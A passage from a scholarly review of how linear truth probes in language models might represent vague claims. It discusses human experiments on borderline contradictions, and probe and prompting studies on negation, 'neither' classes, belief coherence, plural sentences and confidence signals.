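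Bonini and colleagues then tried terms they considered precise, such as being at least of average height among 30-year-old Italians, an average the students presumably didn't know. The gap was even larger, with average answers of 171.5 cm and 150.5 cm. The researchers concluded that people treat "tall" as having a sharp boundary whose location they don't know. They suggested that people would rather fail to apply a word than apply it wrongly, so both groups gave answers well away from the supposed boundary.

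This would support epistemicism as a theory of how people think about vague words, but the result depends on the question's wording. The questionnaire asked for the smallest height at which a man is tall, but the sentence with the blank only said that a man is tall "if his height is greater than or equal to" some number. Someone who thinks the smallest height is 170 cm could truthfully write 200.

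Serchuk and colleagues tested both wordings on 713 Canadian students. With the original wording, they also found a gap for "tall", between 177.3 cm and 182.5 cm. With the clearer wording, the averages were 166.9 cm for "true" and 173.5 cm for "false", so the gap became an overlap. The gaps for "old" and "long" disappeared.

They don't conclude that "tall" is both true and false of people in the overlap. They think nearly every theory of vagueness can explain nearly any result from this kind of experiment. They also object that the question assumes a precise boundary, so people who think there isn't one can't answer it properly.

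Another of their objections applies directly to probes. People asked for the smallest and the greatest number that fits "equal to two plus two" should show no gap, because they all know the answer. They should also show no gap for "the average mass of extraterrestrial life", because they are all guessing. The matching results wouldn't show that people think about the two terms in the same way. Similarly, if a probe gives 0.5 both to "the coin landed heads" and to "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall", the model may still represent the two claims very differently.

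### Contradictions that people accept

Alxatib and Pelletier asked about compound sentences. They showed 76 students at a Canadian university a picture of five men in a police line-up, whose heights ranged from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches. For each man, the students marked four sentences as true, false or "can't tell". These are the results for the man of 5 feet 11 inches, or about 180 cm:

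| Sentence | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Many more students accepted "tall and not tall" than "not tall". Neither fuzzy logic nor probability theory allows this for a single person's degrees, because an "and" sentence can never have a higher value than either of its halves. The percentages are shares of people rather than degrees, but some individual students gave the same pattern of answers. Of the 34 students who accepted "tall and not tall", 11 said both halves were false and only one said both were true.

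The results are also awkward for epistemicism. If the students thought there was a definite answer they didn't know, we might expect more of them to choose "can't tell". An epistemicist could reply that people dislike admitting ignorance and choose "false" as the cautious answer. But then the students should also have called the contradiction false, since it would be false wherever the line was.

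Alxatib and Pelletier think that "tall" has a strong, supervaluationist meaning (tall on every precisification) and a weak, subvaluationist one (tall on at least one). People normally prefer the strong meaning because it is more informative, so they deny both that a borderline man is tall and that he is not tall. With the strong meaning, "tall and not tall" could never be true of anyone, so people switch to the weak meaning, on which the sentence describes a borderline man, who is tall by some standards but not by others.

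*Contradictions at the borders* (Ripley, 2011) reports the circle-and-square experiment that Lawry found inconclusive. In it, 149 students saw seven pairs of shapes, ranging from as far apart as the screen allowed to touching. Each student rated one sentence, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", for all seven pairs from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

The average rating was just above 2 for the first and last pairs and reached 4.1 for the third. But more than half the students gave at least one pair a 6 or a 7, and the most common maximum was 7. These ratings conflict with fuzzy logic, which allows a contradiction to be at most half true, or 4 on this scale. The averages seem to fit fuzzy logic because the students disagreed about which pair deserved the highest rating, so averaging their answers lowered and smoothed the peak.

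The numbers below are invented to show how this happens:

| | Pair B | Pair C | Pair D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Second student | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Third student | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Every student fully agrees with the contradiction once, but the average never goes above 4. Similarly, if we averaged probe scores from several models, or for several vague words with different boundaries, the result could look like a gradual change in truth even if each score jumped from one end of the scale to the other. We should therefore look at the individual score curves before averaging them.

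A defender of fuzzy logic could say that a rating of 7 sometimes means "I fully agree that this is half true". Ripley doesn't rule this out, but points out that we would then need a different scale to measure degrees of truth.

People might also change their standard for "near" halfway through the sentence. Ripley tested one version of this idea by showing some students a shorter sentence, "The circle both is and isn't near the square". If "near" worked like "you", which can refer to a different person each time someone says it, it would keep one meaning here because it occurs only once. But the students agreed with the shorter sentence about as much as with the longer one. People could still apply a single meaning more strictly to one half of the sentence than to the other. Ripley thinks this explanation and his own view, that such contradictions are true, fit the results best.

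Probabilistic models can fit results of this type too. In an earlier paper, Égré derives them from a model in which people represent heights with random noise and compare each height with a personal standard, which is stricter for "clearly tall" than for "tall". *A quantum probability perspective on borderline vagueness*, by Blutner, Pothos and Bruza, uses the mathematics of quantum theory, which relaxes some of the ordinary rules of probability. So people could accept borderline contradictions without using fuzzy logic.

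These findings make contradictions a poor test for probes. Language models learn from human-written text, and people seem to use "he is and he isn't" to describe borderline cases. If a probe gave "Ann is tall and not tall" a score of 0.8, that would be too high for fuzzy logic and far too high for probability theory, but the model might simply have learned this use. We would therefore learn little from the score about how the model combines degrees. "Tim is tall and Tek is not" avoids this problem because, when Tek is taller than Tim, it has no obvious second meaning that could make it true.

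The wording of a negation can also matter. Alxatib and Pelletier describe an earlier version of Serchuk and colleagues' work, in which people judged "Tim is not tall" to be something other than true or false when Tim was a borderline case, but judged "It is not the case that Tim is tall" to be true. The answers for longer sentences did not fit any single account of negation. A probe test should include both wordings, because a difference between their scores might come from English rather than from the probe.

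### Probes and logical words

Researchers have tested probes on "not", "and" and "or", but with ordinary facts instead of borderline claims. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) compiled true and false statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish translations, with versions using each of the three words. According to Bao and colleagues, Bürger's team found that the truth direction for affirmative statements did not line up with a more general truth direction, and designed a probe to account for this.

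Bao and colleagues used the same statements to see whether the problem was in the probes or in the models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a probe as successful if it scored true statements above false ones more often than chance.

| Model | Topics on which probes handled "not" |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
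| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The choice of probe made little difference except in the weakest models. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that earlier failures with "not" were mostly due to the models rather than the probes. That is plausible, but "better than chance" is a low standard. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes reversed the answers for negated sentences in some layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the choice of layer matters.

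Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". All the probes did better than chance, but on three topics they did noticeably better with "and" than with "or". As a check, the researchers also trained probes on simple statements about animals in a version of the model with random weights. These probes scored at or only slightly above chance, so probe training had not created a truth direction by itself.

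We can't tell from these results which rule the scores follow. When the only values are 0 and 1, the smaller of two values always equals their product, so fuzzy logic, probability theory and classical logic all agree. Bao and colleagues also measured only whether true compounds scored above false ones. A probe could separate the two perfectly whether it gave a half-true compound 0.25 or 0.5.

### When a failure is only a failure

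Suppose that, in a test on borderline claims, the probe gives "Ann is tall and Ann is not tall" a score of 0.5. Fuzzy logic predicts this score, but there are less interesting explanations. The probe learned from simple statements, so its direction may mean very little for the activations of a long compound. Or the activations might contain a rough average of the evidence for the two halves, with "and" having almost no effect.

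Crisp claims can help us choose between these explanations. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example about the number of stars in the Milky Way, "the number is even" and "the number is not even" should both get about 0.5. But on every view, exactly one of them is true. The next table compares compounds of crisp and borderline claims, where each simple claim has a value of 0.5.

| Compound | Fuzzy degrees | Probabilities | Average of the halves |
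|---|---|---|---|
| The number of stars is even and it is not even | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ann is tall and she is not tall | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The number of stars is even or it is not even | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ann is tall or she is not tall | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coin A landed heads and coin B landed tails | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Coin A is shiny and coin B is old | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For the crisp claims, the fuzzy column gives the expected degree of truth, which follows the rules of probability.

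We need the crisp claims to tell a probe that measures fuzzy degrees from one that averages the two halves of a sentence, because both would score the borderline claims the same way. If a probe gives 0.5 to every sentence in the table, it is probably not handling "and" and "or" properly, and we shouldn't credit it with a fuzzy logic. We would have evidence for fuzzy degrees if a probe followed the rules of probability for the stars and the tossed coins but not for Ann or for the shiny and old coins.

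Probes had weaker results for "or" in Llama-3.1-8B. A score well below 1 for "Ann is tall or she is not tall" might therefore reflect the probes' general difficulty with "or", though it might also count against the probabilistic view.

The order of the claims needs checking too. Many probes read the activations at the end of the sentence, where the last claim could have more influence than the first. Suppose a probe responds only to the last claim. If the first claim has a value of 0.75 and the second 0.25, the probe will give the compound 0.25, which is what the minimum rule predicts. If we swap the two claims, the minimum is still 0.25, but the probe's score will rise to 0.75.

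## What experiments on language models have found

Researchers have mostly tested truth probes on crisp claims, so the results show how scores differ when a model has or lacks a fact. A few studies of models' answers and ratings include vague claims. None of the studies below tested a probe on a graded series of vague claims with the facts supplied, such as "is tall" for every height from 168 cm to 188 cm.

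### Invented cities, drugs and words

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Their city dataset has 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 that they label "neither". The "neither" statements in all three datasets are about invented things, as in "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". They made the names by counting which short runs of letters follow each other in real names and generating new names with the same patterns.

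The statements were deliberately simple, with unambiguous, checkable answers. The true and false statements therefore belong in the "crisp, fact known" cell of the two-by-two table, provided the model has learned the facts. The "neither" statements belong in the "crisp, fact missing" cell, but the fit is imperfect. The city of Staakess, for example, is invented, so no atlas could settle where it is, and some philosophers would say that a sentence containing a name that refers to nothing is neither true nor false, whatever anyone knows. But a model cannot distinguish an invented city from a real one missing from its training data, so the statements are still a reasonable test of missing knowledge.

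A probe with one axis has a single projection to work with. The three-class probe has three, because it combines three linear probes. One separates true statements from all the others, the second does the same for false statements and the third for "neither" statements. The method rescales the three projections, raises *e* to the power of each, and divides each result by the total. This gives three shares that add up to 1:

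| Rescaled projections (true, false, neither) | True share | False share | Neither share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0, 0, 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

In the last two rows, truth and falsity have equal support, so a one-axis probe could return 0.5 for both rows. The three-class probe can distinguish a statement with little support on either side from one with support on both. We might expect support on both sides if a model were ambivalent, in Schiffer's sense, about a borderline case. But the training data had no label for that pattern, so we don't know whether the probe would produce it for "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall".

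Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let one-axis probes abstain. They used extra labelled statements to work out which scores are typical of each label, and counted a statement as "neither" if its score was typical of both labels or of neither. The probes still often labelled statements about invented things "true" or "false".

The three-class probes matched the labels much better, and the version that reads every token in a statement also transferred best to datasets it was not trained on. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that language models encode a third signal, distinct from true and false.

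That seems right, but it is less clear what the signal means. Every "neither" statement contains invented names, and no true or false statement does, so a probe could do well by responding to unfamiliar names without detecting missing support. One could check this with a text that first gives Staakess's location and then repeats the claim, which would make the fact available while keeping the name unfamiliar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also want more work on whether their invented statements capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts.

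### Are truth and falsehood opposites?

The probe directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions align, is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. All the similarities between the "true" and "false" directions were above −1, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take this as evidence that truth and falsehood do not lie on a single axis.

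The third class could produce this result by itself. Suppose the true statements are at (1, 0), the false ones at (−1, 0) and the "neither" ones at (0, 3), so that truth and falsehood lie on one axis. A difference-of-means probe that separates true statements from the rest subtracts the average of the other two groups, (−0.5, 1.5), from (1, 0) and gets the direction (1.5, −1.5). The direction for false statements is (−1.5, −1.5), at a right angle to the first. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained their probes differently, but the same problem can occur with their method. The angles are therefore good evidence that "neither" statements lie off the axis from false to true, but weaker evidence that this axis doesn't exist.

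They also tested whether the "true" direction affects what a model writes. They moved the activations along the direction just before the last part of a statement, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". They then measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random ending. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for the three-class probe's direction and 0.16 for a difference-of-means direction. They didn't run this test on the "neither" direction, so that signal might be information that the model's later layers don't use.

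### "Neither" as suspended belief

Dies and colleagues applied the three-class probe to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using the same datasets. They interpreted a "neither" classification as suspended belief. Suspending belief usually means considering a question, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, without taking a side. The datasets' "neither" statements include "Dostab is a scencer". Someone who has never seen either word hardly has a question to consider, so "no belief" might be a better description.

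This choice affects the stability scores because the premises used to test a belief include the suspended ones. For example, the stability of a model's belief that Oslo is in Norway depends partly on whether the model keeps that belief under the supposition that the invented city of Norminsk is in the invented country of Jamoates.

The cutoff for belief is also surprisingly low. Dies and colleagues set it at the lowest True share among the statements that the probe classifies as true. With three classes, this can be barely more than a third. If "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall" had shares of 0.36 for True, 0.32 for False and 0.32 for Neither, it would count as one of the model's beliefs.

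### Do the three shares fit together?

If the shares are degrees of belief, the share for one statement should be consistent with those for related statements. Dies and colleagues tested this with conditionals of the form "Given x, P", where x and P are statements from the dataset. In the logic they use, the conditional has the same status as P if x is True or Neither, and is Neither if x is False. The shares for x and P therefore limit which shares the conditional can have. Suppose P has shares of 0.7 for True, 0.2 for False and 0.1 for Neither, and x has shares of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

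| Rule for the conditional | Limit in this example |
|---|---|
| Its True share is no higher than P's True share | At most 0.7 |
| Its False share is no higher than P's False share | At most 0.2 |
| Its Neither share is no lower than x's False share | At least 0.1 |
| Its Neither share is no higher than P's Neither share plus x's False share | At most 0.2 |

If the probe gives the conditional 0.75, 0.12 and 0.13, it breaks the first rule by 0.05. The smallest repair raises P's True share and lowers the conditional's, so that both are 0.725, and adjusts their other shares slightly. Dies and colleagues measure incoherence as the root mean square of the changes this repair makes to all nine numbers, which is about 0.014 in this example.

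At most 0.21% of the measured pairs obeyed all four rules exactly, but the typical repair was small. The last column below uses the example's arithmetic to show how badly a probe would have to break the first rule alone to need a repair of that size.

| Dataset | Median distance from coherence | Equivalent break of the first rule |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| Medical indications | 0.052 | 0.18 |
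| Word definitions | 0.062 | 0.21 |

Dies and colleagues call these adjustments modest, which is fair for the cities. But an average over nine numbers can hide a fairly large conflict between two of them, and a True share that is 0.21 too high could easily change a verdict.

Even the small distances are weak evidence that the shares are beliefs, because the researchers trained the probe for conditionals on labels that follow nearly the same logic as the coherence test. A probe that reproduced those labels well would be roughly coherent even if the model had nothing like coherent beliefs.

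The first rule also fits ordinary credences poorly, because evidence can make a claim more likely. Your credence that Ann is over 180 cm should rise if you suppose that she is a professional basketball player, but the rule doesn't allow the conditional's True share to be higher than the original one. Dividing the True share by the sum of the True and False shares would remove this restriction. Dies and colleagues tried a second method that leaves out the Neither share in a similar way. Its ranking of beliefs by stability was somewhat similar, but it pushed most stability scores towards 1. The researchers describe the probe's probabilities as estimates of how far the model supports a claim, not direct observations of its credences.

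They also compared the scores with behaviour by pairing statements that had similar True shares but different stability, then having a simulated user challenge the model's answer three times. The model's confidence in its original answer changed more for the less stable statement in 30 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36, and entirely below zero in one. Stability therefore seems somewhat connected to behaviour, but the experiment can't show whether missing information or a vague word made a belief fragile.

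### Plural sentences with all the facts stated

*Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) gives the model all the relevant facts in the text, so missing knowledge can't explain its results. In one of its 100 scenarios, a card has five hearts, three of them red. The model has to label "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red" as true, false or neither. On the theory that such sentences have a truth-value gap when a group is mixed, both labels should be "neither". Each scenario has ten versions, including "All the hearts were red" and cases in which every heart is red, which makes 1,000 items in total.

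These items belong in the "fact known" column of the two-by-two table, but they require an additional row. "Red" might be vague, but the scenario specifies which hearts are red, so any doubt about "The hearts were red" comes from how a plural sentence applies to a mixed group.

Seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did almost perfectly on the sentences with "all" and "not all", and on groups whose members were all alike. For mixed groups, they labelled both the positive sentence and the negated one "neither" in only 5% of scenarios on average, and both "false" in 38%. The best model, Gemma 2, chose "neither" for both in 15%. The labels depended heavily on negation. Across the models, 40% of the positive sentences got "neither", while the negated ones got "neither" 8% of the time and "false" 84% of the time.

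The labels also depended on how many members of the group had the property. When about half did, models labelled the positive sentence "neither" in 56% of cases, compared with 30–34% when only one member had the property or only one lacked it. They labelled it "true" in 6% of cases when one member had the property, 9% when about half did and 25% when all but one did. People also tolerate a few exceptions to sentences like this. These figures are averages over many scenarios and seven models, which can hide sharp cutoffs, so the rise from 6% to 25% may not reflect a degree of truth that grows with the share of members with the property.

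Nakshbandi and colleagues tried three other prompts. The table shows the averages over all seven models.

| Prompt | Both sentences "neither" | Both sentences "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 5% | 38% |
| States the rule for plural sentences | 11% | 53% |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | 1% | 55% |
| Asks the model to list each member first | 14% | 32% |

The models differed far more than the averages show. Stating the rule raised Yi-1.5's share of "neither" answers from 1% to 56%, but it raised Llama 3.1's share of "false" answers from 54% to 99%, even though the rule says that neither sentence is true or false. Listing the members helped several models with the mixed groups, but it lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy on the uniform groups from 100% to 79% and made DeepSeek's answers unreliable.

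When models reasoned step by step and called the positive sentence false, 92% of their explanations restated it with a word like "all". Read that way, "The hearts were red" is a precise claim and plainly false. Nakshbandi and colleagues conclude that the models work out when a plural sentence would be true and then treat it as false in every other case. They add that such explanations may not describe what the model computed, and that their prompt mentioned "all", "some" and "none".

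The prompt also told models to act as a strict logician, which could explain part of the preference for "false". Textbook logic has no third truth value, so avoiding "neither" might be a reasonable way to follow that instruction. Repeating the experiment with a more neutral instruction would help test this explanation.

The experiment tests only the model's answers, which may differ from what a probe would find. In Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's tests, models that had to choose a label often overused one, and Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct overused "false". The good results for "all" and "not all" make a general preference for "false" less likely here, but a model could still represent a mixed group differently from a plain falsehood and give the same answer for both. Running a probe on these items, with "All the hearts were red" as the plain falsehood, would test whether it does.

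### Contradictions, puzzles and ratings

A model's activations may also carry information about whether a statement makes sense. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, tested this in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with 85 prompts based on 17 cases. Each case had a main statement, such as "This sentence is false", three rewordings and a coherent control on a similar topic. A linear probe separated the coherent prompts from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5. Lee always tested the probe on cases whose prompts were all left out of its training data. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the prompts reached at most 0.54.

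The probe does not separate falsehood from impossibility, because a coherent statement can be false. "A square is drawn inside a circle" is coherent whether or not anyone has drawn one. The experiment is also small, and every coherent prompt was a control, so the probe might have detected something else the controls had in common.

One of Lee's cases resembles a borderline case. Someone has replaced every plank of a ship, and it is unclear whether it is still the same ship, even though no fact about the planks is missing. Lee had 12 "underdetermined" prompts from three such cases, and the model called 7 of them paradoxes. The probe put them in the same class as contradictions, so it can't show whether the activations distinguish the underdetermined prompts from contradictions. If coherence and truth have overlapping directions, a truth probe might give "Ann is tall and Ann is not tall" a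 low score because the sentence looks like a contradiction, even if the model represents Ann as a borderline case.

*Breaking the Chains of Probability* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) comes closer to comparing vagueness with ignorance. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache asked four GPT models to rate five sentences separately for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, each from 0 to 1. The vague sentence was "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall", and the unknowable one was "The number of stars in the universe is even." The design is sensible because separate ratings could show a difference that a single score hides.

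Each kind had only one sentence, rated 20 times. The vague sentence is also an inference with "therefore", so a low truth rating might mean that the reasoning is bad. The sentence about the number of stars had an average indeterminacy rating of 0.865, the same as "This sentence is false", so a high indeterminacy rating does not distinguish a missing fact from a paradox.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache emphasise that the three ratings added up to more than 1 in 66% of cases. Random ratings would do so more often, because three numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1 five times in six, or about 83% of the time. The researchers mistakenly put this figure at half, and so suggest that a rate well above 50% would be a sign of bias. They do not claim that the ratings reveal a hidden variable in the model, and other models might use the three scales differently.

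Labels for vague standards can also be unstable. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked models whether a fixed check could settle various rules. When he reworded borderline rules, two models changed their labels 33% and 44% of the time, compared with 5% and 7% for clear rules.

### Several signals of confidence

Reading a middling score as the model's credence assumes that the model has a single credence for the probe to measure. Two studies of questions with definite answers suggest that this assumption may be too simple.

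Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied models from three families on four sets of questions. They had each model answer each question 50 times, then trained a linear probe to predict the share of correct answers from the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual shares. A middling prediction has a clearer meaning here than a middling score from an ordinary truth probe, because the training data include questions that the model gets right about half the time.

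Even so, the share of correct answers doesn't measure a model's degree of belief, because a model that gives the same wrong answer all 50 times scores 0 even though it may be very confident. Like a calibration test, the method needs settled answers, so it can't be used on borderline claims.

Miao and Ungar trained a second probe to predict the model's stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two probe directions was below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions were almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar argue that the model contains information about its own accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

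Perpendicular directions can still give related scores. For example, if all the activations lie on the diagonal, at points such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), the projections onto (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equal for each statement. The angle also depended on the method. When Miao and Ungar subtracted average activations instead of training probes, the similarity reached 0.26 if the model only stated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 if it also answered the question. Stated confidence and accuracy clearly differ, but these results don't show that they are unrelated.

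Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared four signals in the same conversations. One was a probe that he trained to predict whether the model's first answer was correct and then left unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B, when the user just asked again and the model repeated a mistake, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. The score also rose when the user gave the correct answer and the model switched to it.

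Of the other three signals, the model's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, while the probability it gave to the text of its answer often rose. The third, the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true, barely changed unless the user argued for a wrong answer. Tran found that the probe result held up on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B, but not for four other models. The result may therefore be peculiar to a few models, but it shows that a probe trained on correctness can still give higher scores to repeated mistakes.

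If these signals disagree about a crisp question, "the model's credence" could refer to any of them. Someone who reads a probe score of 0.5 as uncertainty should say which behaviour the score is supposed to predict, such as changing an answer or expressing doubt.

### Vague claims and activations

The table shows where each study fits.

| Study | Claims | Relevant fact | What the researchers measured |
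|---|---|---|---|
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | Crisp | Known for true and false items, missing for "neither" items | Activations and answers |
| Dies and colleagues | Mostly crisp | Known for true and false items, missing for "neither" items | Activations and answers |
| Miao and Ungar | Crisp | Known for some questions, missing for others | Activations and stated confidence |
| Tran | Crisp | Known for some questions, missing for others | Activations, answers and three other signals |
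| Nakshbandi and colleagues | Plural, with possible gaps | Stated | Answers |
| Lee | Contradictions, paradoxes and puzzles | Usually nothing missing | Activations and answers |
| Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache | One vague, one unknowable, three others | Stated for the vague claim | Ratings |
| Rhodes | Rules, some of them vague | Not the issue, since the question is how to check the rule | Labels |

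The cell for "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall" contains one sentence about John, and the researchers asked for ratings but did not look at activations. A few "synonym" claims in the word dataset may also be vague, but they aren't labeled as such.

A three-class probe would be a good start on filling the gap, because it could also help show what "neither" means. The table gives the expected Neither share under three interpretations.

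| What "neither" detects | "Dostab is a scencer" | "Ann is over 180 cm", height missing | "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar names | High | Low | Low |
| Missing information | High | High | Low |
| Lack of a clear verdict, for any reason | High | High | High |

All the "neither" statements that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used are of the same kind as the one about Dostab, so their results fit all three rows.
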